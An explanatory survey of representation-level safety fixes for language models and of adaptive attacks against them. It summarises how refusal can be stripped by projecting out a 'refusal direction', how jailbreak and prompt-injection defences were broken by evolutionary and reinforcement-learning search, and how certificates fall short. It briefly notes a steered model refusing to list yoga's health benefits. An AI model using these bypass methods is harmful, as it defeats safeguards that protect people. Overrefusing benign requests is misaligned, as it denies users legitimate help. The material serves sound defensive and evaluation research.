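# Representation-Level Safety Fixes and Certified Guarantees Against Adaptive Attackers

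## The edits, the attackers and the two kinds of claim

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Companies that build these models usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon. Newer methods, called representation-level fixes, act on the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. Researchers disagree about how well these fixes work against someone who is trying to defeat them.

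A developer who suppresses a harmful capability in this way and sees no failures in testing may not have removed it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge with dangerous uses. They then trained it by rerouting, which makes a model's internal states for harmful content unlike the original ones, and the score fell to 26%, about what guessing would give. Five attacks that searched for better prompts raised it to at most 28%. Six more attacks altered the model's internal states or its weights (the stored numbers that training sets), and the best of them brought the score back to 66%. A tester who had tried only the prompt attacks would have had decent but misleading grounds for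 thinking the knowledge was gone.

Both results are correct, but they concern different attackers. Most of the dispute over these fixes depends on which attacker a claim is about and whether a test or a proof supports it.

### Representations and directions

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a small network adds the output of a computation it runs on each token position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Any text therefore produces one vector per layer at each token position, and each of these vectors is called a representation, or activation.

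Many researchers suspect that models encode concepts as directions in the space of these vectors. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the representations at the token positions just after the instruction, where the model is about to reply. For each layer and position, they subtracted the average harmless representation from the average harmful one to get a candidate direction. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to find the candidate that best suppressed refusal when removed and best produced it when added, with little other change in behaviour. In all 13 models they studied, the largest with 72 billion parameters, a single direction, called the refusal direction, had both effects.

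It is less clear whether this direction is the only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same subtraction but computes a separate direction for each split of its prompts. It treats the results as evidence that the directions are relevant to refusal, but not as proof that refusal works through them.

Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of thousands, and the harmful prompts average (5, 5) and the harmless ones (2, 1). The difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing v by its length gives r = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that points the same way.

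### Projection and steering

Projection removes from a representation h whatever part of it lies along r:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

Here h·r is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For h = (5, 5) it is 3 + 4 = 7, so projection subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). For h = (2, 1) the dot product is 2, and projection again leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two averages are now equal. This is the idea behind linear guardedness, the property that no linear predictor can recover a concept from a representation better than a constant guess.

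Steering adds a chosen vector, scaled by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

With v = (3, 4) and α = 1, the harmless average moves from (2, 1) to (5, 5), which is the harmful average. With α = 0.5 it moves halfway, to (3.5, 3), and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. When Arditi and colleagues steered models toward the harmful average, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

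Steering shifts every representation by the same amount, so one that started far from the others stays far from them. Projection removes each representation's component along r, so the size of the shift varies between representations. Developers can also choose where to apply an edit. Arditi and colleagues steered at a single layer but projected at every layer, in both cases at all token positions. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) defines steering as adding a vector at each layer, with a zero vector wherever the developer wants no change.

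Some edits change a representation only under certain conditions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction by taking a model's average representation as the ordinary assistant and subtracting its average when playing other characters. Its "activation capping" changes a representation only if the component along that direction falls outside a normal range, and moves it just far enough to bring the component back to the limit. In the toy example, with a floor of 4 along r, (5, 5) would stay put and (2, 1) would move to (3.2, 2.6).

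Extra code around the model makes all of these edits while the model runs. The alternative is to change the weights. Arditi and colleagues showed that projection has an exact equivalent in the weights. Applying the same formula once to every matrix that writes into the representations prevents the model from producing anything along r. Rerouting also changes the weights, but through training, so no simple formula describes the change. The difference matters to a defender because anyone with a copy of the model can delete the extra code, whereas a change to the weights is stored in the model file and takes some work to undo.

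Arditi and colleagues projected out the refusal direction as an attack, to make models comply with harmful requests. The same formula is a safety fix when the direction it removes represents something dangerous, so advances in either use tend to advance the other.

### Four attackers

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the defender's claim. They also hold that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. For representation-level fixes, it helps to rank attackers by how much access they have to the model.

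1. The prompt-only attacker sends text and reads the replies. Some services also return the model's scores for each possible next token, which makes the search easier, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, count that as a separate level of access.
2. The gradient attacker can compute, through the defended model, how a small change to the input would alter any internal or output value. The attack still has to arrive as text. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which examines a defence that detects jailbreaks from representations, gives this attacker the defence's directions and detection thresholds as well, but no power to change the weights.
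3. The internal-input attacker skips the text and alters the vectors directly, either where tokens first become vectors or at some later layer. No string of real words need produce the vectors this attacker uses. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, call one such attack unrealistically strong, and include it as a stand-in for the worst case.
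4. The weight-holding attacker has the model file and can train it further. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that this attacker can also switch off any filter outside the model. In their view enough further training undoes any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make it expensive.

Customers of a fine-tuning service fall between these levels because they supply training data, but the provider does the training and never shows them the weights. Published threat models also draw the lines between levels differently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, gives its strongest attacker full access to the model's parameters and gradients but does not let the attacker train the model further or write the opening words of its reply. A defence that does well under those rules may still fail against someone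 who downloads the model.

Each attacker on the list can do everything the previous ones can, so a defence that truly withstands the gradient attacker also withstands the prompt-only attacker, but the reverse does not hold. Experiments with more access do not always do more damage, because a powerful attacker may still use a weak attack. Nasr and colleagues find current gradient methods for language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. When Che and colleagues compared further training with the best of five prompt attacks, training did at least as well on 64 of 65 models. Compared with private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, it did at least as well on 60 of 65.

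### Attack success rate

Most papers report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that this rate is better read as an estimate than as a property of the model, much as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates something about a wider group of patients. What the rate estimates depends on the harmful requests chosen, the attacker's resources, the test for success and how the study combines repeated tries. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things and measure them properly. The paper finds that jailbreak studies often do the equivalent of comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another.

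Repeated attempts make an attacker much more likely to succeed. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who makes a hundred attempts against the same model has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The choice of judge also affects the measured attack success rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical outputs to eight automatic evaluators. On the same 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under an attack that adds an optimised string to the request, one evaluator gave a success rate of 1.9% and another 7.7%. A human annotator found 5.0%. The two evaluators' results even differed on whether Llama-3 was safer than the older Llama-2, while the human labels showed little difference. The labels come from one person, so they are only a reference point. Still, on all eight evaluators, removing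 the refusal direction was far more effective than the added string, by between 58 and 91 percentage points. Attack success rates therefore seem able to establish large differences but unreliable for small ones, including those that claims of near-perfect defence depend on.

An attack's success can depend on the instructions given to the model. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-2 7B, 22.6% of harmful requests succeeded with the model's standard safety instructions and 79.9% succeeded without them. An attacker who has the weights can leave the instructions out.

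### What a test shows and what a proof shows

A developer who reports a low attack success rate is making an empirical claim that the attacks tried rarely or never succeeded. For one of the models that Zou and colleagues built, the success rate was 0.0% for eight of nine attacks and 7.9% for the other, which altered the input vectors directly. These results are good evidence about those nine attacks but much weaker evidence about a tenth. How much weaker depends on how strong the nine were and whether anyone had designed them against this particular model.

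Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal", meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does. Random testing is poorly suited to this because it can easily miss rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately. They calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

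Even when nobody is attacking, a true empirical claim may not extend to conditions that were not tested. *The Assistant Axis* reports that capping reduced harmful and bizarre replies without loss of capability. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) then found that capping thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages. This finding does not contradict the original results, which do not cover users who write in other languages.

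A certificate is instead a proof that no attack in a defined set changes a stated outcome, either with certainty or with a stated probability. In the toy example, suppose a detector blocks every request whose representation has a component above 3 along r. The harmful average (5, 5) has a component of 7. Adding a vector to it cannot lower that component by more than the vector's length, so no change shorter than 4 can get it past the detector. The number 4 is called the certified radius. The proof covers infinitely many changes, including ones nobody has thought of, without anyone having to run an attack. The calculation is far harder for real networks, and one common method, randomized smoothing, certifies a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

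The proof does not cover changes longer than 4, and rewording a prompt might easily cause one. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes the same problem in Erase-and-Check, a published defence that deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. Its theorem covers harmful requests with an added string up to a fixed length. A harmful request written as role-play has no added string to delete, so the theorem, though still true, does not cover it, and the outcome depends on what the filter and the model would have done anyway.

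A less obvious problem is that a certificate of this kind guarantees that the outcome will stay the same, but the outcome may be wrong. The harmless average (2, 1) has a component of 2, so the detector lets it through, and no change shorter than 1 will alter that. If a dangerous prompt produces such a vector, the certificate guarantees that the detector will still let it through after any change that small. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a useless classifier that returns the same answer for every input and therefore earns a certificate on all of them.

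A single paper can make both kinds of claim. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies a limit on the risk that a filter misses an attack, but the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can try many times, so the paper tests that case instead. With the limit set at 10%, at most 7% of attacks got through, even when the attacker had 100 tries at each. This result is encouraging, but it has the same weaknesses as any other test result.

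Researchers hold three positions on these difficulties. Sceptics, including Nasr and colleagues, argue that a defence should not be trusted until well-resourced attackers have designed attacks against it and failed. Others, including Zou and colleagues, favour changing representations. They argue that the internal states that produce a harmful answer do not depend on the trick that elicited it, so a fix aimed at those states should also stop tricks nobody has seen. Advocates of certificates, as in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), argue that only proof can end the cycle of defences and attacks.

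## The sceptical case: defences that looked strong until attackers adapted

An attacker can study a finished defence and try different attacks until something works, while the defence stays the same. Sceptics think most tests of language-model defences ignore this advantage. A typical test takes prompts that worked against earlier models and counts how many still work. Those prompts weren't written to beat the new defence, so a low count may only mean that they are out of date.

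Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, state an informal theorem that for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. For example, a filter that blocks a list of known prompts word for word will score perfectly on that list, but a reworded prompt will get past it. The perfect score is therefore almost no evidence that the filter would stop prompts outside the list.

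Sceptics recommend testing defences with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, by someone who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. If defenders later patch the defence, they need to test it with a new attack, because the old one has become another fixed test.

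None of this would matter much if fixed tests usually gave the right answer anyway. The evidence that they don't starts with image classifiers.

### Hidden gradients in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input, often a photograph, with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient. They compute how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error, adjust the pixels slightly to increase that error, and repeat. By 2018 this was the standard way to test a defence, and several new defences seemed to withstand it.

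Athalye and colleagues found that many of these defences left the classifier about as easy to fool as before and only made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples. They called this fault obfuscated gradients. Some defences included a step such as rounding, which has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so that a gradient computed on one run misled the attacker on the next. A few passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

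The study covered nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier, but offered no proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially by approximating the missing gradients or averaging over the randomness, while staying within the designers' own threat models. One team of designers had dismissed a stronger attack on their randomised defence as computationally "impossible". Such an attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

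A weak attack can also make a defence worse if it is used in training. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%. The designers had trained their classifier against an attack that worked poorly on the encoding, so the training did not make it robust to a better one.

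In the designers' own tests, adversarial examples made for a different classifier reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. More access should never make an attacker worse off, so the full-access attack must have been malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues list similar warning signs: one step along the gradient works better than many, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or an attack still fails when it may change the image without limit. Passing these checks doesn't show that a defence works, but failing one is a good reason to distrust high reported accuracy.

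### Designing an attack for a particular defence

Designers responded to the criticism by trying adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that designers did this for almost no defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas, and got around every one with existing techniques. All but one of the design teams replied when contacted, and all who replied agreed that the attack worked.

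Many of the designers had reused an adaptive attack that beat a different defence in an earlier paper. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting from the defence itself, first reading its paper and code to find the component that everything else depends on. Complicated defences often fail once a single part does.

The attacker then needs an objective, a number for the attack software to push up or down. It should improve only when the attack gets closer to succeeding. One of the thirteen defences flagged an image if adding random noise shifted the classifier's class scores unusually, because its designers believed adversarial examples were more fragile than real photographs. Existing attacks did produce such shifts, because they aimed for either extreme confidence or the smallest possible change. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for an altered image whose scores matched those of a real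 photograph from another class. The detection rate, which the designers had claimed was 71.4%, fell to 17%, and then to zero once the objective also accounted for the noise. The designers had mistaken features of known attacks for properties of all attacks. Anyone building a detector on a language model's representations, as JBShield's designers did, could make the same mistake.

A poor attack objective can be hard to spot. The designers of another of the thirteen defences, which used a separate detector for each class, "seemed to have done everything right". But their attack was partly optimised against detectors that did not affect whether it succeeded. With a better objective, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could lower these figures much further, so "broken" here means that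 the defence was less robust than claimed.

The last check is whether the optimiser, which searches for the best value of the objective, is making progress. Against one defence designed to scramble gradients, the search jumped about and found adversarial examples only by luck. Averaging the gradient over many nearby images gave the search a steady direction, and the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%. A simple test is to give the search more steps and starting points. If the result barely changes, the search has probably found most of what it can.

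Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adapting attacks to particular defences cannot be automated. AutoAttack, the best automatic attack suite of the time, had been run on four of the defences they studied. On two of those, it only partly succeeded, while a hand-built attack succeeded completely.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues extended the argument to language models in October 2025, in a study since published at the USENIX Security conference. They attacked twelve defences against two threats, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user.

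The defences belong to four families. Prompting defences put extra instructions or markers around the text. Training defences change the model's weights. Filters use a separate model to screen inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search, choosing for each defence whatever they thought most likely to work:

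- Gradient search, which they ran on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model proposed a text, saw the reply and a score, and revised its proposal over five rounds. It had 32 such sessions per target, and the researchers updated its weights as it went.
- An evolutionary form of random search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per target.
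- People, more than 500 of them, in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the twelve had originally reported success rates near zero. The automated attacks brought most of them above 90%.

| Defence | Family | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Evolutionary search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Evolutionary search | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
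| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Evolutionary search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Evolutionary search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
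| MELON | Secret knowledge | Evolutionary search | 89% |

The evolutionary-search figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The rows come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

MELON runs the model a second time on a different task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times, since a planted instruction should have the same effect in both runs. On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had its paper and code.

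The study's best evidence against fixed tests comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no defence added. A standard set of planted instructions never succeeded against the model, while the evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time. Even a useless defence added to this model would therefore have scored perfectly on the fixed test.

GPT-5 Mini was also the hardest model to attack. With defences in place, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would have closed the gap, which is plausible, but they did not show it. Human competitors did better than the search. At least one of them succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%.

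Of the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested, only Circuit Breakers, the rerouting method of Zou and colleagues, acts on representations, and it failed completely. None of the twelve used projection or steering. Nasr and colleagues class Circuit Breakers with defences trained on known attacks, which fits poorly with its designers' view that it targets harmful internal states regardless of which attack produced them. One failure in one experiment, even a total one, is weak evidence about a whole class of methods, and other researchers have since tested rerouting more closely.

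The view that adaptive attacks need human experts to design them has held up less well. In March 2025, the best AI agent in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) broke 18 of 24 image defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) had AI agents write and improve attack algorithms, starting from more than 30 published ones. The best resulting algorithm forced the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign to print a chosen word in every trial, compared with 82% of trials for the best earlier automated method. The agents had developed this general attack on three unrelated models, without tailoring it to MetaSecAlign. Most of the gains came from recombining published ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. *Claudini* argues that automated research of this kind should now be the minimum test for any defence.

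### What an attacker learns from failing

The benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) separates an attacker's learning from mere repetition. It pitted language models against each other in 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model had to keep a password secret, and in another it had to judge a paper on its merits while the attacker controlled part of the text. Only the attacker remembered earlier rounds.

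In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the fifteenth round, the totals had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% and were still rising. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

More attempts produce more successes even if the attacker learns nothing, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three of the scenarios. With fifteen attempts each, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those without memory won none. The sample is small, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

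They also replayed successful attacks. An attack worked again 67% of the time against the model it had originally beaten, and 12% of the time against a different model. Testing a new defence on a library of old attacks can therefore make it look stronger than it is, because most attacks that beat one model apparently won't beat another, even if a different attack would.

These models had no special defence, and most of the attacks still failed after fifteen rounds. Memory can help the defender too. In a separate comparison, letting the defending model remember the conversation cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%.

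*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks using deceptive pop-ups succeeded against web-browsing agents about 92% of the time on average. Most of the defences also did little against fixed pop-ups, so this average is weak evidence about the effect of adaptation. The result for SnapGuard, which looks for signs of tampering in screenshots, is more informative. SnapGuard held the fixed attack's success rate on one kind of agent to 15.9%, largely because plain borders in the screenshots happened to set off one of its checks. After a small language model revised the attack for at most ten rounds, the rate rose to 80.6%.

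Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their original attack pages, and it caught all of them. But it had learned to flag pop-ups, so it also raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless ones on the same sites, depending on the type of agent.

### Why language models make the problem harder

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes image classifiers as the easy case. An attack on a classifier had a clear aim, which was to produce a wrong label, and a clear limit, such as changing no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255. Researchers have worked on that problem for a decade and still haven't solved it.

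The problem is hard even to define for language models. "Harmful" has no formal meaning, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. The attacker can input any text, and some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. It isn't always clear what should count as an attack. If a user types out something dangerous and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but nobody has learned anything from it.

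The problem is also harder to solve for text than for images. Gradients are useful for finding attacks when the input can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can but words cannot. In early 2025, people working by hand still found worse failures than software did, so defenders had no strong automated attack to train against. Rando and colleagues call existing defences ad hoc, including adversarial training on a model's internal representations, and argue that none yields a system whose security anyone can formally analyse.

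Most studies use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack that works on the target may also make the judge mislabel the answer. A defence that screens its answers with the same judge would get a perfect score, because it would block every answer the judge marks as harmful. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

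Rando and colleagues report the opposing view that preventing one behaviour everywhere may be simpler than getting every answer right, and it deserves more attention than they give it. An image classifier must remain able to give every label, because each is right for some picture, but a language model never needs to give instructions for making a nerve agent. Much of the hope for representation-level fixes depends on this argument, which assumes that someone can define where the forbidden behaviour begins.

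### How far the record generalises

Attackers have broken many defences, and *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) adds eight more. The sample does not appear to have been selected to favour attackers. Athalye and colleagues took every paper at the conference they examined that met their criteria, and Tramèr and colleagues did not select by result. But Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies and the paper by Rando and colleagues, so much of the record reflects what one group of unusually good attackers can do.

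Adversarial training is the main exception. Its goal is to choose the classifier's weights θ so as to achieve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change to the image, ε the largest change allowed to any pixel, and ℓ the classifier's error. The inner part finds the most damaging change and the outer part trains the classifier to withstand it. The attack runs again throughout training, so the classifier always faces examples made for its current weights.

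Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences in their 2018 study and could not fault two, both forms of adversarial training. The better one kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, where most of the others fell below 10%. Adversarial training has since improved. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists 98 robust classifiers for essentially the same test, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). The ten that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from it range from 43% to 71%. So at least one idea has survived years of attempts by attackers who knew how it worked, which past failures alone would not lead us to expect.

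This success is limited. The best of those ten classifiers still mislabels about three in ten tiny photographs after changes a person would hardly notice, and training against one kind of change gives little protection against others. Nasr and colleagues add that the benefit depends on generating fresh attacks during training. Training on a stored collection of attacks has failed for images and for text, and they say the three training defences in their study used this method.

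The sceptics' study, by Nasr and colleagues, also left out a promising group of designs called "plan-then-execute" systems. In these, the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues excluded them because their attack would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Including them would have changed the study's score of twelve out of twelve, though they note that such systems suit only some tasks.

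Athalye and colleagues hold that a defence is no more robust if it makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise asked whether a defence can be beaten, not how much work that takes. This is a sensible standard for a claim of security, but it can hide a practical benefit. In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. If submissions were independent, someone with ten tries would have about a 69% chance of success in the first case and 4% in the second. That reduction would be valuable to a provider that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests.

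The benefit was inconsistent, though. Attacks on GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting succeeded slightly more often with MELON than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded 43.7% of the time with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Defences can also make an agent less useful to ordinary users. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries in successful searches from 13 to 46, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Requiring more queries also deters attackers only while a provider can limit or monitor their attempts. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep trying until their computing budget runs out.

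## The case for changing a model's internal representations

Attackers can always write another prompt, so a developer who blocks prompts one at a time will never block them all. Supporters of representation-level fixes conclude that developers should target the model's internal representations instead. A model that explains how to make a weapon has to compute the explanation, however the request is worded, and a developer can change that computation.

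Zou and colleagues give two further reasons for hope. First, developers can't list every input that might produce harmful text, but they may be able to collect good examples of the harmful text itself. Second, a model writes its answer one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep control at every step, and the defence can interrupt at any of them. On this view, the defence has something like the advantage within a single answer that sceptics usually attribute to attackers, who need to succeed only once.

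### Evidence that attacks share a mechanism

Removing the refusal direction makes models comply with harmful requests, but this alone doesn't explain how ordinary jailbreaks work, since they change only the prompt. Arditi and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks affect the same direction in a small chat model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions three ways: unchanged, with an optimised string that defeats refusal, and with a random string of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations and the refusal direction, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

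The similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction stayed high when a random string was added to harmful requests, but fell to about the level of harmless requests when the string was optimised. The parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the optimised string. This result comes from one string on one model, and an earlier study had found that such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Perhaps a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

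In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) extended the test to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four kinds of attack: GCG, which uses gradients to find a string to append to the prompt; PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm; and a set of human-written jailbreaks. For each attack, they averaged how far the successful prompts had moved the model's representations. All four attacks moved the representations away from the refusal direction much more than chance would explain.

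They then tried to undo the movement. While the model read a successful jailbreak, they reset its component along the refusal direction to the average for plain harmful requests:

h′ = h − (h·r)r + mr

The first two terms are the projection formula, and m is that average component. In the earlier toy example, m is 7. If a jailbreak had moved the harmful average (5, 5) to the harmless average (2, 1), the reset would reverse it exactly, because projection leaves (0.8, −0.6) and adding 7r restores (5, 5). On the real models, this reset made all four attacks largely ineffective.

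The reset is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the measured movement, because steering toward the harmful average makes models refuse even harmless requests and so might also block a jailbreak that worked in some other way. But on Llama-3 and Mistral, the movement's cosine similarity with the reverse of the refusal direction reached only about 0.5, so most of the change the attacks made to the representations was in other directions. Suppressing the refusal direction seems to be an important part of how these four attacks work, but these results don't show that every attack must do it.

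### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

If attacks work by suppressing one internal signal, a developer could train the model to refuse when that signal is missing. This is a form of latent adversarial training, which applies the idea of adversarial training to representations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version:

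min over θ of E[ ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], where δ minimises ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) subject to |δ| ≤ ε

Here x is a harmful prompt, f is the model up to some layer, g is the rest of the model, and θ is the weights of both. The refusal is y, the harmful answer is ỹ, and ℓ measures how badly the model predicts a given answer. Each training step first finds the vector δ, of length at most ε, that makes the harmful answer most likely, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues add such vectors at four layers, at the positions of the prompt's tokens.

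In the original results for Llama-3-8B, combining this method with similar training on the input vectors cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%. It also cut the success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, from 48.8% to 6.8%. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers still found prompts by hand that bypassed the defense.

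The search for δ takes many extra passes through the model. ReFAT, the method of Yu and colleagues, skips the search and removes the refusal direction instead. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, removing the direction at every layer for a random share of them. It also trains on helpful answers to harmless requests, without removing the direction, to keep the model useful. Because training changes the refusal direction, ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It removes the direction only during training, so the finished model runs at its normal speed.

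Yu and colleagues justify the shortcut by arguing that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst thing an attacker could do. They compared it with 99 random changes of equal length, and refusal directions from the last few layers did more damage than most of the random changes. Random changes are a weak comparison, though, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost always nearly at right angles to any given concept direction, as Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond forgetting*. A search guided by gradients would be a much harder test.

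The results for Llama-3-8B are still good. The table gives the original attack success rates from Yu and colleagues, averaged over three automatic judges.

| Attack | Original model | Latent adversarial training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| PAIR | 29.9% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 7.1% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 53.3% | 45.0% | 10.4% |

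ReFAT's biggest lead is in the last row, which is unsurprising because it trains against that attack. On prompt attacks, the two methods are roughly level. ReFAT needs much less compute, using 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass compared with eleven of each for latent adversarial training. R2D2, an older method that runs GCG throughout training, needs 2,566 forward passes. ReFAT also reduced capability only slightly, with MMLU falling from 65.9% to 65.2%.

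The latent adversarial training column comes from the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. Yu and colleagues measured a GCG success rate about ten times the 0.9% in the original paper. They used different requests and judges, and their rates for the untreated model were also higher, so this isn't a failed replication, but it does show that a low success rate on one test is weak evidence of robustness.

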